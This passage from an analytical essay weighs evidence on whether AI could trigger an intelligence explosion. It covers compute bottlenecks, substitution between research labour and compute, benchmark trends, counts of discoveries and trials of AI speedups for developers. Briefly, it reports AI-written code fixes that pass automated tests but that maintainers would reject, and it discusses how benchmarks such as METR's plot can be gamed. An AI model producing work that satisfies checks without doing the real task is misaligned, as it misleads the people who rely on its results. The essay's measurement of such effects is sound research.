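Davidson's first objection is that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply labor by thousands or millions. In the table above, doubling labor raises research effort by 39% at σ = 0.8 and by 41% at σ = 1. No factory data could reliably distinguish the two, even though research effort has a ceiling at σ = 0.8 and not at σ = 1.

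Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because they might need experiments to find out which new methods work.

Economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that raising every colleague from the level of the median employee to that of the best would make progress six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but researcher quality is important because a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment has in effect doubled K, which raises the ceiling.

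Better software has a similar effect. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. The usual reply is that only experiments near the scale of frontier models matter, and their number stays the same because frontier models grow too. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

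Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good argument if software progress came from research. But if much of it came from the larger training runs, it could have continued even while a shortage of experiments held research back.

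Davidson also argues that the low ceilings are hard to believe. Someone who accepts σ = 0.5 has to think that trillions of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, could at most double the pace, even by running smaller experiments, designing better ones and optimizing every piece of code. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and has some doubts about anything below 30. Conversations with AI researchers informed this judgment, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

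Finally, the production function treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input, but there may be several routes to better AI. Some, such as improving the software around a model or using a model's output as training data, might not need many large experiments. A company could then choose the route that makes the best use of abundant labour. But to sustain an explosion, at least one of these routes would have to allow a lot of progress.

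Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, so σ is between 0.83 and 1. Davidson says the difference within this range matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but it seems to matter sooner. With a thousand times the labor, research effort rises about 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives software progress of that size in a year about a 15% chance. Ho's estimate is within Davidson's range, so the two disagree less about this extreme outcome than you would expect from their arguments.

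### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Ho expects bottlenecks mainly because of limits on training compute, which are separate from limits on compute for experiments. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. That number is simple to interpret if the saving is the same for small and large models, but for some of the most important methods the saving varies with model size.

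In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho illustrates this with experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. Over that range, its advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, without any new invention.

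The other big contributor was Chinchilla, a 2022 finding about how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Its payoff also grows with scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, attributes a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the innovations that Gundlach's team studied. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700 to that gain, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else, or roughly 9% a year.

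If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries came from just two, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, those benefits would stop growing, and the estimates of r in the previous section would be too high.

The evidence leaves a lot untested, however. Gundlach's team trained models with at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23, a factor of 100,000, and the pattern might change over that range. The experiments also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks explains a large part of software progress. For example, a small model can learn from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The gain from data might depend less on scale, and Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before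 the review without much growth in training compute.

So AI researchers might get around the limit by building better training data, or by finding new methods that save a lot of compute at today's scale. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. But people's failure to find them so far is weaker evidence about what a much larger and more capable workforce could find. Ho also believes software has been improving about tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold rate behind many estimates of r, and correcting that rate makes an explosion look more likely. Ho found the net effect of the two corrections unclear, but ended up thinking an explosion less likely than before.

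### The tasks AI cannot do

Even with plenty of chips, research could stall because AI can't do all of it. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes this problem. If 10% of a job has to run at the old speed, the whole job can go at most 10 times faster, however fast the other 90% becomes.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters assumed that AI research would go 5 times faster once AI surpassed the best human coders, 25 times faster once it surpassed the best AI researchers, and eventually 2,000 times faster. For those speedups to be possible, tasks still done at human speed could make up at most 20%, 4% and 0.05% of the original work. Newman doubts that all of the work will speed up so evenly, since it includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and checking safety.

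The forecasters had anticipated this objection and argued that progress depends on the quality of experiments as well as the speed of running them, so an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double progress without speeding up any of the coding. Newman replied that research has many more than two components, and that a gain in one can't make up for delays in all the others. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which Newman expects AI to acquire after it learns to carry them out.

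In the exchange that followed, one commenter explained that AI at the 25-fold milestone would probably have to match the best human experts at nearly everything in the job except vision. No human tasks would then remain to slow the work down, and an AI that was only as good as a person at the hardest tasks could still do them many times faster. Newman agreed that his argument from Amdahl's law had mostly rested on a misreading of the milestones. The argument still gives a reason to expect those milestones later, because the last few percent of tasks could take a long time to automate. Once AI has reached them, an objection to extreme speeds has to rely on bottlenecks in experiments and chips.

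Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, models the period before full automation. Suppose AI can do a share a of research tasks, L is now the number of human researchers, and σ measures how well one research task can stand in for another. Then research capacity can never exceed:

L·(1−a)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI automates 90% of research tasks (a = 0.9), the human researchers can all move to the remaining tenth and put ten times as much work into each task. If research needs every task in fixed proportions (σ = 0), capacity can rise to at most 10 times what the humans could do alone, which is Amdahl's law. If σ = 0.5, abundant automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work, and the limit is 100 times. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it is about 370 times. Amdahl's law is therefore the most pessimistic case, and a company might speed up far more than tenfold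 while humans still do a tenth of its research tasks.

### More capable or more efficient

Reaching that limit would take an unlimited supply of AI labor. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of AI improvement. AI becomes more capable when it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient when the same chips produce more or better work on tasks it can already do.

In the standard growth model, enough mediocre researchers can do the work of a genius, but in Tadepalli's model, adding more of them doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

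An intelligence explosion requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. Without gains in capability, the work that only people can do eventually limits progress. A company whose AI gets more capable but no more efficient has to spread the same chips over more tasks. If it has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, it can never get more than 2,000 researchers' worth of effort, even if AI can do every task.

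Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which have to exceed 1. For efficiency, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two figures, 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The return is 3.45 after removing the part of the trend that came from more compute.

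This suggests that the cost of running AI is a bigger obstacle than the shrinking list of things AI can't do. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs over their plausible ranges. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency estimate is uncertain, again largely because some gains depend on scale. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth. The highest, based on the prices of open models, is about 3.2-fold a year. The lowest is the 9% a year left after removing Gundlach's scale-dependent gains. If that figure were right, the return would be about 0.1 and the loop would quickly die out. However, the 9% figure measures efficiency in training AI, while the model requires a figure for efficiency in running it.

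The capability estimate may be too optimistic about judgment because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, measured mostly on software work. Deciding which line of research to abandon might take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look more likely, and the possibility that AI will choose research directions better than any human, which makes one look less likely.

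### Experiments on substitution

The most direct way to measure σ would be to vary the inputs on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

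The survey would provide little evidence about a ceiling, because the answers would be nearly the same with or without one. At s = 0.5, managers who answered perfectly would estimate that doubling their staff produces 39% more progress if σ is 0.8, and 41% if it is 1. The gap is much wider with a hundred times the labor, which would raise research effort about 2-fold at σ = 0.5, 5-fold at 0.8 and 10-fold at 1. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but one could run a hundred times as many AI agents, so the version with AI labor is the most promising.

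In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such data as missing, and no AI company appears to have published a randomized trial of this kind. METR (2026) proposed a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget above which humans become more cost-effective than AI at an optimization task once the cost of experiments is included. METR's example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. This measures both labor and compute in dollars, but it doesn't show how much one can replace the other.

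*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the closest thing to a test of whether judgment can replace compute. It gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, which included choosing training data and training language models. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote all the code. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip. *TasteVal* then compared the chip time that the AI models and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

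The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the production function, its judgment was equivalent to a 2.3-fold increase in K, which would raise a ceiling from 2 to 4.6. The leading models' compute advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

These results support Davidson's claim that smarter researchers can get more out of a fixed stock of chips. But the models' final scores, regardless of the compute used, showed no such acceleration and doubled about every 15 months throughout. AI was improving much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems and chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the test does not cover deciding what to work on. And 40 hours on one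 chip cannot show whether good judgment reduces the need for experiments near the size of a frontier model, which is the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

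## Benchmark trends and rates of discovery

The models in the last two sections depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, but benchmark scores are plentiful. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, benchmark scores should rise more per month with each new model, and discoveries should come faster in fields where AI does research. Skeptics and people who expect an explosion look for these signs mostly in the same two charts, and disagree about whether the charts show them.

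### Two ways to draw a trend line

The ECI pools 37 benchmarks, by the count of the writer Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI combines them with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this formula to an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the ECI works on the same principle. Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

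A straight line on such a scale is partly a result of convention. If a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a = 1, a one-unit rise in ability increases that chance to 73%, and a second one-unit rise increases it to 88%. The two steps count as equal only because of how the formula defines ability.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, set AI models the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

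p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if k is 0.6 it is a tenth as long. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one of METR's eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips. The newsletter puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds and GPT-5's at about three hours, roughly 5,400 times as long.

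### The latest values and their error bars

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because the model solved almost all the tasks in the test, and a near-perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. METR also had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about a year of progress at recent rates.

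METR answered with a longer test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of METR's update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because someone has to spend a week on a week-long task to time it, and partly because long projects rarely come as self-contained problems that a computer can grade.

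In spring 2026, outside analysts estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the ECI. Todd had heard that this estimate was slightly too high.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that the trend's slope is much more robust than its level. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length. Counting the people who failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the times it recorded for those tasks were too short, and its horizon estimates for the newest models are too low.

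### No runaway in the public scores

Ramez Naam's main empirical argument is that public benchmark scores have improved rapidly but without runaway acceleration, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace.

The early record fits the view that growth in time horizons has depended on growth in training compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that both historically grew about three- to fourfold a year. Companies therefore appear to have gotten roughly proportional returns on the compute they bought, though a chart of time horizons by date can make the progress look self-sustaining. If this relationship holds, progress will slow when growth in compute purchases slows, unless something else starts to drive it.

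Naam (2026) also argues that benchmark tasks are too clean. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates each model's 80% time horizon from its ECI score and compares this with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside the companies. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam gives a much larger ratio, 133 to 1, between a reconstructed frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1 and an OpenAI figure that works out to about 12 minutes. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each model with itself.

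Independent evidence supports the complaint. According to METR's *Notes*, the organization found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an earlier version of METR's time-horizon test, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises. AI companies train their models for such tasks. With so few tasks in that range, one or two extra successes noticeably lengthened a model's horizon.

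All of this is a good reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as "can replace an employee for a week", but it is a weaker argument about the speed of progress. If real work were always 33 times harder than the benchmark, the horizon on real work would double just as often and trail the published one by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam replies that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If the slowdown lasts, it would be the most damaging evidence against the charts, but so far the evidence covers four months at one company.

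### A faster slope since 2024

Naam is right that the public scores show no runaway growth, but their pace has changed. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve just because it fits the data already seen.

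Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and the mathematics index). The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upward also predicted well, so the test can't rule out continuing acceleration.

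The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks that can't be checked this way. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, since all of them could reflect the same change in training.

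Different choices of models and tasks give very different rates for the time horizon:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Recent models, METR's original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Recent models, tasks of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Tasks of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The start date accounts for most of the difference between the first row and the rest. METR (2026) changed the tasks in January, which shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 to 89 days. The new tasks alone therefore raised the estimated annual growth from 10-fold to 17-fold, an increase large enough that many people would accept it as a sign of acceleration.

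The trend also depends on which success rate is used. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% horizon had risen steeply up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to its earlier slope. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown, but some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated its latest values.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always take equal improvements in AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the uneven scale may account for some of the early speedup. It can't account for the later growth,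 because the horizon kept doubling quickly in a range where each doubling takes more real improvement.

Whether a single model appears to be on trend can depend on the choice of scale. Todd saw that Mythos Preview was on trend on one chart, but on Anthropic's AECI it appeared to make six months of progress in two. A commenter pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, which one of them converted to Epoch AI's scale. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew a later AECI chart with different sets of models and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by a moderately steeper line, fitted quite well.

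I would not, on this evidence, dispute the speedup of 2024.

The cause of the speedup is still unclear. A forum comment by Popst notes that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, so AI help can't have caused it. Popst suspects a temporary boost from new training methods, which companies could scale up quickly because they had started from almost nothing. *METR Time Horizons* made a similar guess early in 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once those methods used a large share of the compute. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign yet of a slowdown or a further speedup, though a new set of tasks could hide either.

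### Counting discoveries

Benchmarks use problems with known answers, so counting new discoveries is a more direct way to measure progress in research. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which uses every public data series they could find on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They chose January 2026 as the point when AI might begin to have an effect, and looked for a change in slope. They counted all discoveries, whether made by people or AI, because AI's role is often overstated or left out. They used AI agents to collect and analyze the data, and expect that some mistakes remain.

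Cybersecurity had accelerated sharply. The last column below gives the share of the 2026 flaws whose records credit AI.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate relative to 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

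The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. AI may be finding many flaws that matter little, or the attacks may come later.

Cunningham and Rush thought acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Old lists of open problems are a better measure, but they are short. Mathematicians had been settling just under two of Ben Green's 100 problems a year. By August, AI had helped settle one and a half more,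 along with the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's 1998 list.

Algorithms, the category closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and that pace did not change in 2026. AI had contributed five improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, but they made up a fairly small share of the total. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek concluded from the contest that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead."

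Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported advances on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model that cost very little to run. People may have spent more on using AI to look for security flaws. AI companies may also be keeping algorithmic discoveries secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models. The public record is therefore weakest on AI research, the field where an intelligence explosion would begin.

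### Mathematics as the test case

The flat series in the August study included the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010, all by people, had lowered the record by 0.0024, to 2.3713. OpenAI published a much faster AI-generated method in October, and in November proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Extrapolating the series in August would not have predicted this drop of 0.12, which is about fifty times the progress of the previous decade and a half.

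It was one of several such jumps. The AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. As late as April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorized so much had not made a single new discovery.

Patel now expects AI to improve at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. Progress in mathematics was sudden because a computer can check an answer and use the result to train a model, and Patel argues that AI research offers plenty of similar checks. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that raise one such score tend to raise others. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text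 and first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and both proved useful almost everywhere. Patel thinks AI that is good at this kind of research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before anyone can improve a model's score on a metric, someone has to define a metric that captures what they want and that a model can't game, then build the data and exercises for it. Patel's answer on data rests on a study that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that the data improved mainly through better filtering and more synthetic data. Neither filtering nor generating data requires expertise outside machine learning, so an AI trained as a machine learning researcher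 might do both.

This addresses the data better than the metric. A model that predicts text slightly better may or may not be better at running a project for a month, so that ability has to be measured too. Checking results also takes far more resources than it does in mathematics. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Testing a new training method, by contrast, may take a large training run.

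### Judging research

Mathematicians had also chosen many of the problems in advance. Riemann, Smale and Green posed precise questions that their colleagues agreed were worth answering. An AI researcher has to decide which question to ask, and often has to judge a proposal before there are results to check.

Current models are poor at tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

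Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested research judgment directly in *TASTE*. Models read 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and picked the better one in each. In August the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

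With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test is too small to show that the newer models are worse than the older ones. But none of them came close to the human score, while in the same months the same companies' models were solving famous problems in mathematics.

How much this counts against Patel depends on which research has to speed up. The value of a safety proposal may take years to become clear, and experts often disagree about it, whereas a company can test a proposal to cut training costs. In *TasteVal*, where models could run experiments and get quick feedback, the best model reached the experts' scores with less than half the compute. AI could therefore speed up the search for more capable models well before it can tell which safety research is worth doing.

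## Studies of how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers

Benchmarks measure what AI can do alone, but so far AI has sped up research mostly by helping people. Measuring that help requires comparing people's work with and without AI. The best-known comparison is a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025.

### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

According to the bloggers Willison and Dubach, 16 experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from their own open-source projects for a METR study. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not distort the comparison. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

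The slowdown result is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap between people's measured speed and the speed they believed they had matters more, since many later estimates of AI's speedup rely on such beliefs.

Earlier trials had found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company in which randomly chosen developers got a tool that completes code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

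### The control group walks away

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR nevertheless thinks that AI now speeds developers up, partly because its data are missing some people and tasks. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

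A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI saves about 20% of the time across all ten tasks, but the trial will show a saving of only 5% if the developer leaves out the 20-hour task.

Other problems made the data harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and some worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so their hours were hard to count. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away regardless of how useful they found AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

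Selection may have affected the original trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

The true speedup is probably larger than the trial measured, but we can't tell from the trial by how much. People's refusal to work without AI is only weak evidence of how large the speedup is, since the developers in 2025 thought their AI tools were helping when the tools were slowing them down.

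METR has also estimated speedups without a control group. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate, from 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats the method as a way to find an upper bound. It covers only work that people chose to give to AI, some of which they might never have done by hand.

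### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests the average active developer wrote each month rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

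In this observational study, developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, and the early adopters had already been unusually productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They link a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

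Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request nearly doubled in size. But the company's total number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterward, though that measure would not reveal slow damage to the code.

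Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference may partly explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

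### From code to finished software

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effect of AI through to published software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier and never adopted it, then compared how their output changed.

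Together, AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but the number of releases (numbered versions that developers publish) rose by only 30%. The table shows the increase at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for code-completion tools and for agents supervised by a developer.

| Stage | Code completion | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
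| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work unsupervised account for the rest of the 180%. Demirer and colleagues count these agents' effect on releases as zero because the agents can't publish a release themselves, so the 30% total may be too low.

Supervised agents increased the lines of code developers wrote eightfold, but the number of releases rose by only a fifth. This is the skeptic's best evidence that speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process as much.

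Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

[0.75·G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponent corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of reviewing and assembling it. (This is a different elasticity from the one between research labor and compute.) Even if G were infinite, the next stage would grow by a factor of only 1.59. Over all five steps from lines of code to releases, infinitely productive code-writing would yield about 9% more releases.

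However, supervised agents have already exceeded that limit, with a 20% gain. The limit applies to a tool that only writes code, and agents also help with later steps. The skeptical argument therefore holds only if some of those later steps still depend on people. The bottleneck has been moving toward the end of the process as tools improve.

Counting releases can also hide progress, because the count stays the same when a developer puts twice as many new features into each release. And because nobody randomized adoption, some of the measured gains may come from people picking up new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23% more commits in the long run.

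New software also needs users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. The difficulty of finding users matters less for an intelligence explosion than for the economy, because an AI company can use a better training method without waiting for customers to discover it.

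The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect on early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, jumped when Opus 4.5 came out. The study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models arrived. Few non-users remained by then, so that comparison is weak. The cause matters for the feedback loop because better models could keep raising output, while learning to use a tool raises it only once.

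### Asking the staff

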